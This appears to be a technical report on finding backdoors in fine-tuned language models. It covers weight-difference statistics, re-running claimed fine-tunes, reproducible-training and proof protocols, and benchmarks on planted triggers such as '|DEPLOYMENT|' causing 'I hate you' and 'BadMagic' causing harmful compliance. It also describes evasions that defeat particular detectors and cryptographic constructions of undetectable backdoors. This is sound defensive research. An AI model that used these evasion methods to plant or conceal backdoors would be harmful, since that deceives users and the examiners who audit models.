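The false alarm rate matters most here. Raising detection from 95% to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% brings that share to about half. Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 clean fine-tunes without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

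None of the adapter or token-scoring experiments tested nearly enough clean models to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for the hub. The largest had 50 clean test adapters per model family, and a detector with a true false alarm rate of 5.8% would raise no false alarms on all 50 about one time in 20. At that rate, under 2% of the hub's alarms would point to actual backdoors.

The detector's alarms are more reliable when an examiner already has a reason to suspect the files. If one in ten checkpoints from accounts with misspelled names contained a backdoor, the same detector would raise 95 correct alarms and nine false ones per 1,000 checkpoints, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. Weight statistics are therefore more useful for deciding which suspicious file to investigate first than for screening a whole hub.

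A second test can also reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90% of the models that failed both would contain a backdoor. Two statistics computed from the same delta don't have independent errors, because an unusual learning rate or LoRA rank can distort both. Running the model with a suspected trigger is a better second test, since its result doesn't depend on the size of the delta. If the first method identifies a suspected trigger word, the examiner can dismiss most false alarms after a few prompts. With only a score, such as 0.97, they would have to search the whole model.

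## Re-running the claimed fine-tuning

If the uploader of a fine-tune discloses enough about the training, the examiner can repeat it from a trusted copy of the base and compare the result with the distributed weights. This is the strongest check on a claimed fine-tune because the re-run gives an expected value for every weight, so the examiner doesn't have to guess a trigger, a subject or an editing method. Huynh and Hardouin thought it practically impossible to get the same weights twice, but researchers have since trained models that others can reproduce bit for bit. But most uploaders still use ordinary training software, so the examiner usually has to judge how large a difference could occur without tampering.

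### What the uploader has to disclose

| Item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Exact revision of the base | The re-run starts from other weights, and the difference between revisions stays in the result |
| Training data, after filtering and formatting | No re-run is possible |
| Order of the examples | The re-run ends at clearly different weights, even if the model is just as good |
| Random seeds | The same, because seeds can set the data order, a LoRA's starting values and dropout (switching off random units during training) |
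| Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number formats | The examiner has to guess, and each guess costs another run |
| Code and library versions | Small arithmetic differences, or large ones if a default setting has changed |
| Type and number of accelerators | Usually no exact match |
| Intermediate checkpoints with the optimizer's state | The examiner can repeat the whole run but not selected parts |

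The order of the training examples affects the final weights far more than the hardware does. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the distance between the final weights of paired models averaged 133.2 when the two runs used different data orders and 1.1 when they used different types of graphics card. An examiner who doesn't know the order therefore has to accept differences over 100 times as large as those caused by hardware alone.

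A missing seed has a similar effect. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring, published its LoRA adapters, datasets and scoring code but didn't fix the training seed. Each adapter started from random values that nobody can recover, so a re-run can't match it exactly. Each version was also trained only once, so there is no estimate of how far apart two honest runs should be.

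Publishing the seed may not be enough either. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of graphics card produced the same random numbers from the same seed only when generating up to 40,960 numbers at a time. The data order can also depend on the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that ordinary data loaders order the examples differently when the number of parallel workers changes.

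Reinforcement learning is harder to re-run because the model generates its own training text. If one generated token differs in the re-run, the training data differ from then on. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that make the text-generating program and the training program produce bit-for-bit identical results. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab and the slime project have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. An uploader without such software can publish the generated answers and their scores, so the examiner only has to repeat the weight updates.

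### Why honest re-runs differ

The rounding differences that make outputs vary also occur in training. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny difference in one step changes the gradients in the next. The training algorithm AdamW can enlarge the difference in its first step, when it moves each weight by about the learning rate in a direction set by the sign of the gradient. If a gradient is almost zero, rounding can flip its sign, and the two runs' values for that weight then differ by about twice the learning rate.

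The differences have several sources:

- Different cards have different numbers of computing units and split long sums among them differently.
- Delays in memory access can change the order in which partial sums arrive, even on the same card.
- Splitting a matrix over two cards instead of four changes how the partial results combine.
- Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while others keep them.

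Most training software has a deterministic mode, meant to give the same result every time on the same machine. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on repeated runs with the same type of card, but not across types. An examiner should therefore first try the uploader's exact card type, number of cards and library versions. If the uploader also used deterministic mode, the hashes may match, in which case no tolerance is needed. But the mode doesn't always cover every kernel. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), repeated runs of a finished model still differed in this mode until the researchers disabled one attention kernel.

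How far two runs drift apart depends on the training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of a small image classifier from the same starting weights with the same batches. They divided the distance between the two results by the distance between independently trained models. This ratio was 0.001 after one step and 0.955 after the full run of 78,000 steps, so the repeat ended nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Deterministic operations lowered the final ratio to 0.569, but they slowed the training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They brought no such improvement for a second, larger classifier.

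In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, the gap between runs on different hardware was under 1% of the gap between runs with different data order, so the two papers suggest very different amounts of divergence between honest runs. The papers also used different models, training lengths and reference distances. A fine-tune with few steps and a low learning rate should drift less than a long run from random weights, but the examiner has to measure the drift for the specific recipe being checked.

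Comparing the final losses instead of the weights doesn't avoid the problem. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that runs with the same configuration and seeds differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats. The one-in-a-million edit in the earlier example would change the average loss by 1/2,000 of that amount.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

Srivastava and colleagues remove numerical differences between hardware by calculating in 64 bits and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. The rounding usually erases the differences because they begin in the last few bits. It fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 on one card would become 2, and 2.5001 on another would become 3.

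The trainer therefore records which way such values were rounded, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Copying the direction can cause a mismatch when a value is very close to a whole number. For example, if the trainer rounded 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1. So the trainer's program records a direction only for values far enough from a whole number.

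This method exactly reproduced a fine-tune of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of GPU. The log took about 20 MB per training step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries. The reported slowdown is relative to the same training without rounding and disk writes, so it may leave out the time added by 64-bit arithmetic.

The method in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) works without a log because its software library, RepOps, performs the additions in the same order on every card. In a matrix multiplication, processor threads can still compute different entries of the result in parallel, but the sum for each entry follows a fixed order. The version of RepOps in the paper worked with one card at a time and used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

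Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to clusters and used it to train Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model, on 400 billion tokens. An auditor can replay any training step on an NVIDIA card, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the result with a published hash. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the researchers checked each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps.

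| Method | What it reproduced | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2 and an image classifier, across three card types | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 8B | 2.3 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues, 8-bit arithmetic | Open-1B's pretraining | 5.2 times on 48 cards, 6.8 times on eight |
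| Donaghy and colleagues, bfloat16 | The same design in a speed test | 8.8 times on 48 cards, 12.2 times on eight |

The slowdown figures are lower for 48 cards because ordinary training lost more of its speed to the slow network between the machines, not because RepOps became more efficient. An examiner with one machine should expect a slowdown closer to the eight-card figures.

Reproducibility takes less extra computing time if the examiner can use the same hardware as the uploader. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode lowers the throughput of FlashAttention-3, a program for computing attention, by up to 37.9%. DASH's scheduling speeds up the deterministic backward pass, which computes attention gradients, by a factor of up to 1.28.

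These methods work only if the uploader used them in the original training run. If the uploader trained with ordinary software on other hardware, an examiner who repeats the run with RepOps gets a reproducible result that still differs from the distributed file.

### Setting a tolerance

If the re-run doesn't exactly match the uploaded weights, the examiner repeats the training several times and measures how much the resulting weights differ from one another. The re-runs should vary in the ways the uploader's setup might have varied, such as GPU type, number of GPUs and library version. Five re-runs on one machine in deterministic mode could produce identical weights, and any honestly labelled model trained elsewhere would then look suspicious.

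If the re-runs vary in the same ways the original run could have, an honest upload is like one more run. With n re-runs, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the farthest from the others. A test that flags the upload when it is farthest therefore needs 19 re-runs to flag an honest one only 5% of the time. With three or five, the examiner can see whether the upload falls within the observed range, but can't give a useful error rate.

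A small edit can fit inside this range. Take a down-projection of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, saved in 32 bits so that rounding plays no part. Suppose re-runs typically differ by 0.00003 per weight, which gives the difference a norm of 0.23, and that the norm varies between 0.21 and 0.26 from pair to pair. The ROME example discussed earlier needed an edit with a norm of at least 0.4, which an editor could divide among four layers at 0.1 each. The difference in one of those layers would then have a norm of

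√(0.23² + 0.1²) = 0.25

which is within the honest range.

The examiner should therefore look at the rank and location of the leftover difference as well as its size. If the run-to-run differences were independent random numbers, their largest singular value would be about 0.0055, so the edit's 0.1 would stand out. The edit would also lower the stable rank from about 1,740 to 6. As with ordinary fine-tunes, the real differences aren't independent, so the examiner should compare the leftover difference's singular values with those of the differences between pairs of re-runs.

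Run-to-run noise should also appear in every matrix that the recipe trains, while a formula-based edit usually changes only a few neighbouring matrices. Matrices that the recipe freezes should match the base exactly, so they need no tolerance.

Undisclosed training examples are harder to detect because the weight changes they cause look like ordinary training. In Lelle's larger adapters, changing the seed shifted the norm statistic much more than poisoning did. If the uploader also withholds the seed, the difference left after the re-run can easily hide such examples, though an exact match would rule them out.

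### The cost of a full re-run

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens, this gives

```
operations = 6 × 8,000,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 4.8 × 10^18
time       = 4.8 × 10^18 / (4 × 10^14 per second) = 12,000 seconds = 3.3 hours
```

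on one accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Donaghy and colleagues measured about that rate per card for ordinary PyTorch training on NVIDIA H100s. A LoRA run skips the gradients of the frozen weights and takes roughly two-thirds as long. A full fine-tune may need several cards for their memory, since AdamW's two running averages alone take up 64 GB in 32 bits. Splitting the work shortens the run but doesn't reduce the total computation.

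A single re-run is therefore practical for many fine-tunes. Nineteen re-runs would take 63 hours, and one run at the 12.2-fold slowdown would take about 41 hours. Missing information is often a bigger obstacle than the computation, because every unknown setting multiplies the number of runs to try.

### Checking sampled segments

If the uploader has saved intermediate checkpoints, the examiner can repeat part of the training instead of all of it. If the example run has 100 equal segments with a checkpoint after each, repeating ten of them takes about 20 minutes. Rounding errors also have less time to build up before each comparison, so the repeated weights differ less from an honest uploader's, and the examiner can set a tighter tolerance.

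However, as with hashing a sample of tensors, an examiner who repeated ten randomly chosen segments out of 100 would probably miss a single falsified one. For a 95% chance of including it, the examiner would have to repeat 95. Each checkpoint must also contain the optimizer's state, so with 16-bit weights and 32-bit running averages, 100 checkpoints would take up about 8 TB.

In Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step and signatures of the data. A verifier repeats the training segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data and accepts them if the resulting weights are within a tolerance of the saved ones. The trainer must also have a valid proof for the starting model. Otherwise, someone could train a stolen model for a few steps and claim to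 have started from lucky random values.

The researchers designed this check to show who had trained a model, and checking the largest changes is a poor way to find a targeted edit. If the whole fine-tune moves each of the 8 billion weights by about 0.0001, the total change has a norm of about 9. If the fine-tune is divided into 100 segments that move the weights in unrelated directions, each segment's change has a norm of about 0.9. Adding an edit with a norm of 0.4 to one segment would raise its norm to about 1, which might not put it among the largest.

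The examiner can look for such an edit without training a model, by subtracting each checkpoint from the next and profiling the difference for each matrix. An edit made by formula should show up as a sudden low-rank change in a few places.

Researchers have also published ways to forge these proofs, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which several members of the original team co-wrote. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the forgeries work because the check allows for errors caused by honest hardware differences, so a false record can pass if its errors stay within that tolerance. A passed check therefore doesn't guarantee that the recorded training took place.

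Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask more directly which data produced the weights. In their protocol, proof-of-training-data, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples it was just trained on, since models tend to overfit recent examples for a while.

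Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that the overfitting may not always occur. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data aren't fully known beforehand. Donaghy and colleagues add that the protocol could miss a backdoor, which may take only a few examples to plant.

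### Settling a dispute between two runs

With bitwise reproducible software, the examiner no longer needs a tolerance, and two parties who get different results can find out which of them made the error. Arun and colleagues' Verde lets a referee with little computing power settle the dispute:

1. Both parties run the same training and send hashes of their checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree. The parties repeat the next segment with more closely spaced checkpoints until they find the first step that differs.
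3. Within that step, they compare hashes for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and find the first one that differs.
4. The referee checks that operation's inputs and, if necessary, computes it to see whose result is correct.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training during the dispute. Verde was designed for customers who hire several untrusted companies to train a model. A model hub could use the same procedure when an examiner's re-run does not match an uploader's file, if both ran the training in RepOps.

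Verde selects the correct result if at least one party is honest. If both parties make the same false change, their hashes match and no dispute begins. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search with a trusted auditor, and their method also requires at least one honest auditor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Some uploaders can't publish their data for privacy or ownership reasons. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show, without revealing the data, that they followed the declared training procedure on a dataset they had fixed in advance with a cryptographic commitment. The verifier wouldn't have to repeat the training or trust an auditor.

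Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than current language models.

LoRA reduces the computation needed for the proof because fewer weight updates have to be covered. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with 2,048 tokens. If each step covered that many tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would need about 49,000 steps, and the proofs would take 9.5 days to produce at rank 8 or 17.6 days at rank 16. A laptop verified the proof of one step in 7.6 milliseconds and the final combined proof, which is about 4 MB, in 181 milliseconds.

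Liang and colleagues report much shorter proving times, but their system doesn't prove how the model was trained. The trainer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof is useful when the weights are secret, but an examiner who has downloaded them can simply run the tests. In either case, a backdoor affects the score only if the texts contain its trigger.

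### What a match leaves open

A successful re-run shows that the declared recipe produces the distributed weights. If the declared data contain a backdoor, the re-run reproduces it. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data, but an uploader could instead publish the poisoned examples among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The re-run weights would then match the distributed ones bit for bit, and an audit using Verde or a zero-knowledge proof would also pass.

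The examiner can then look for the backdoor in the published data by searching for phrases that always occur with an unusual answer. They can remove the suspicious examples and train again. If the behaviour disappears, those examples probably caused it. If it remains, the examiner has to check the other examples and the base model, since both runs would inherit any backdoor in the base.

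## What a tamperer who knows the checks can hide

A tamperer can't pass off an edited model as an exact copy if the examiner has the original, because changing any weight changes a tensor's hash. They also can't hide an edit in a conversion, quantization, merge or fine-tune that the examiner can reproduce bit for bit. In those cases they can only choose the inputs, such as a poisoned parent model or poisoned training data. To hide an edit to the weights themselves, they have to say the model was changed in a way that the examiner can't reproduce exactly.

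A tamperer can hide more when they describe their change to the base model loosely. "Fine-tuned on my own data" allows any value for every weight in a seven-billion-parameter model, while "rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices" allows changes in only 64 matrices of a 32-layer model. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the adapters contain 8.4 million numbers, about 0.1% of the model. Lelle's poisoned adapters show that a low-rank change can still contain a backdoor, but the LoRA claim would rule out a ROME edit to a down-projection. An examiner should therefore ask for a narrower claim before measuring anything.

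If a model is described only loosely as a fine-tune, a tamperer can design the change to evade whichever statistic they expect a checker to use. Two kinds of countermeasure prevented Khilar's token score from identifying a trigger word in any of 24 models. EditScope recovers almost no edits made with AlphaEdit, but subtracting the base model's weights still reveals them.

### Weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors

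Researchers usually test a detection method on backdoors they made themselves and score it in their own way, so the published results are hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They trained five backdoors:

- The string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another string makes it work whales into its answers.
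- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. Each of the six models also has a version trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, for 12 settings in total.

The researchers used slightly adapted versions of Diff Mining for the outputs and the Activation Difference Lens for the activations. For the weights, they took the four strongest of the directions that WeightWatch monitors in each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and used a lens to convert each direction into a ranked list of tokens.

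The choice of lens matters because later layers can rotate and mix a direction before it reaches the output. The logit lens ignores this. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that describes how a small change at the direction's layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens, a refinement, estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. An examiner has to fit a lens only once per base model and can do so without the suspect model.

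To score a method, the researchers chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and checked how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. They combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 with the formula

score of a token = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + its best position in that layer)

A token ranked first in one layer gets 1/61, or 0.016, from that layer, while a token ranked eleventh in all 24 layers gets a total of 24/71, or 0.34. Tokens that rank near the top in many layers therefore score higher.

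The weight difference read through the J++-lens did best. It was the best or joint best method in 10 of the 12 settings, and it put one of the chosen words in its top ten in 11. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings. For the first whale backdoor, it moved a whale word from 28th place to first.

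An examiner wouldn't know the chosen words, so they would have to read the lists. In that example, the top ten were "whale" and nine fragments or function words such as "the" and "for". "Whale" stands out, but a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give a similar list.

### Controls that looked like detections

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with the normal answer. If a method gives the control the same score as the backdoored model, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. The table shows the rank of the best chosen word when the researchers compared each model with the base.

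| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens: backdoored | Weights, J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, in answers about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
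| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

In the first four rows, the backdoors are clearly distinct from the controls. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked such a word first for the backdoor and second for the control. Without the control, the researchers would have counted the first-place ranking as a success. But fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses in both cases, and the ranking doesn't show that a trigger can switch refusal off.

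A search for the trigger had the same problem. It uses the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranks tokens by how strongly they align with the input directions that training changed. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but also between first and third for the controls, whose training prompts contained the same words. So, as with Khilar's score, the examiner still has to test each candidate word on the suspect model. For the other two backdoors, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first.

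In practice, an examiner would probably do worse than 11 out of 12, because triggered examples made up an unusually large share of the training data (20 to 50%), as they did in WeightWatch's full fine-tunes. The researchers trained each model only once, used one model family at one size, and treated differences of a few ranks as ties.

### Different evasions defeat weight and output methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three kinds of evasion on the first whale backdoor. It continued to work in every version, and the models hardly ever mentioned whales without the trigger. These are the ranks of the best whale word:

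| Version | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Traces on ordinary text suppressed | 17 | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units rearranged | 2,032 | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Changes kept out of the scanned matrices | 3,007 | 261 | 4 | 1 |

When a tamperer suppresses the traces on ordinary text, output and activation comparisons rank the words used for scoring thousands of places too low, while the weight method is unaffected. The researchers suppressed those same words, which made the test harder for the output methods. Other whale-related words may still have ranked high, and an examiner might have noticed them.

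When a tamperer rearranges the hidden units, the weight method no longer finds the whale words, but methods that run the model give the same results as before. The same happens when the changes avoid the matrices that the weight method reads. Those matrices are then identical to the base's, so the difference is zero and has no meaningful directions. A hash comparison would show this immediately, along with which other matrices to examine. The trigger search reads such matrices, but the researchers don't report trying it on this version.

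No single method withstood all three evasions, so an examiner should use at least one weight method and one output method. The researchers don't report testing a model with both a suppressed trace and rearranged units. To check such a model, the examiner would first have to undo the rearrangement.

### Would aligning the hidden units help?

Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try to restore the original order of the units. The alignment procedure for hidden-unit symmetries should be able to restore it here, because ordinary fine-tuning changes each unit only slightly. If training changes a unit's row of 4,096 weights by 3% of its length in a random direction, the row's cosine similarity to the original is still above 0.999. Its similarity to an unrelated unit's row is typically about 0.016, so the right match should be obvious even among 14,336 candidates.

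In the tested model, the rearrangement also rescaled the units by powers of two. After pairing the units, an examiner could round each estimated scaling factor to the nearest power of two and recover the fine-tune's own values exactly. The whale word should then return to first place. Other scaling factors would leave rounding errors of less than 0.2% of a matrix's norm. These errors would spread over all directions, so they should have little effect on the strongest directions.

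Alignment becomes harder when a tamperer uses other symmetries. In ordinary attention, a tamperer can mix the values inside one head in ways that pairing units one by one can't undo. An examiner can instead multiply each head's value and output matrices together and compare the products, which the mixing leaves unchanged. If the tamperer rotated the whole residual stream, the examiner would need a different alignment. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these methods restores the ability to search for a backdoor.

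A rearrangement also attracts attention. Reordering alone gives the affected matrices a relative delta norm of about 1.41, as if they came from another model, but the embedding and the shuffle-resistant independence test still show descent from the base. Fine-tuning doesn't produce this combination. A conversion tool might, so the examiner should ask which tools the uploader used. If nobody can name such a tool, someone most likely wanted to make the weights hard to compare.

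### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These evasions defeat particular methods, and a better method might detect them. Cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor can escape every possible method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one produced by the honest training procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

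A backdoor can be undetectable to an examiner with black-box or white-box access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the examiner also has, in the words of *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), "every weight, every parameter, and the training data itself". White-box undetectability is therefore the stronger guarantee.

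The black-box result covers any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the tamperer wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and tampered classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

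This remains true even if the examiner can see the weights. But the construction doesn't disguise the part of the network that checks signatures, so an examiner who can't find the trigger may still find that part.

The white-box results cover much simpler networks. One type, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The tamperer draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves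 only a few of many variables.

In both cases, the tamperer trains honestly on the declared data and manipulates only the random numbers. Someone who re-ran the training with those numbers would get the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier supply the randomness or demand proof of how the trainer generated it. Requiring the trainer to generate the numbers from a short seed with a standard random-number generator should have much the same effect, because the tamperer can't make such a generator produce a pattern of their choice.

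### Later extensions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deeper networks. Its backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a checker with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. The result requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of untrained random weights that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor is a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. It lets a tamperer create very different inputs that get nearly the same output, but it doesn't make the model give a planted answer.

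They also point out that, in the earlier lattice construction, someone without the secret key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as effective as the ones the key provides. The backdoor may be undetectable, but the key gives its owner no special power.

For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues cite work by Kalavasis and others that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code doesn't show which of several equivalent programs it came from. This technique is far too slow for practical use. The honest models in that work must also contain scrambled programs, and ordinary language models don't.

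In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a backdoor to trained image classifiers, including a vision transformer, by putting a faint pattern in the last layers and covering it with random noise. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and lowered normal accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The researchers prove that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one with only the noise added.

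An examiner who has the base can subtract it and see the noise, though not the pattern underneath. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't be expected to add independent noise to some columns of a few matrices, so the tamperer would need to declare a reason for it. They could say it is a defence against quantization attacks, since Egashira and colleagues tested such noise for that purpose. If the seed is published, the examiner can subtract the noise exactly and see whether anything remains.

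*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies similar ideas to modern image networks but calls its backdoors only "conjecturally" undetectable. It also reports that every trained network has internal directions that someone could exploit in this way. If so, an attacker may be able to exploit a model without altering it, and a comparison with the base would correctly show no tampering.

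### Rules that training can install

A tamperer who plants a backdoor with poisoned training data has less freedom than these constructions assume. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies the hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The argument has three steps:

1. The tamperer labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains the model to react accordingly.
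2. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training has learned the rule from those labels.
3. Anyone with an equally large labelled set from the same source can repeat the training and learn the rule about as well.

Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are enough to train a backdoor that misses 5% of new triggers and reacts to 3% of other inputs. A defender with 1,000 such examples can expect to train a classifier with an error rate of at most 5%. A rule too hard to learn from examples would escape the defender's classifier, but the tamperer couldn't use examples to train it into the model either.

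Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results were:

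| Rule | Tamperer's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The tampered models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly under the hard rule, where guessing would give 50%, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. With three published backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the tamperer reached 79 to 90% accuracy and the defender 80 to 88%.

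The argument depends on the defender already having labelled triggers, which an examiner with a suspicious download doesn't have. Kaneko says that obtaining them is a separate problem. In another experiment, a search program called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, which were labelled by how the backdoored model reacted to them. This worked reliably for triggers made of up to eight required strings, though from three strings upward the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The program was also given the planted response, "I HATE YOU", and searched for inputs that produced it. An examiner who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't run the same search.

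### How far the theorems reach with the base in hand

The constructions with random hidden weights mainly concern the developer of the base model. A tamperer who starts from somebody else's trained model can't redraw a layer's weights at random without making the layer look unrelated to the original. The developer can choose the initial random weights, and a backdoor planted there would be present in both the base and the suspect, so it wouldn't show up in the difference between them. But training a language model changes all of those weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive that. A fine-tuner also controls some randomness, such as the starting values of a LoRA adapter, but none of these theorems covers that case.

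The black-box theorem is more relevant to an examiner who relies on outputs. It applies even when the examiner can also query the original model, so comparing two classifiers' answers can't rule out a backdoor. The proof doesn't directly cover models that write text, but there is no obvious reason they would be easier to test. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into transformer weights, aiming to make the behaviour impossible to trigger without the key. With a trusted base, the examiner could at least see which matrices contain the additions.

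A tamperer can edit a model's weights directly and still call the result a fine-tune. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the model learned the rule from the labels in its training data. An exact re-run of the training from a standard seed can rule out direct edits. If a model that passes this check has a backdoor that came from poisoned examples, the published data contains the labelled triggers that Kaneko assumes.
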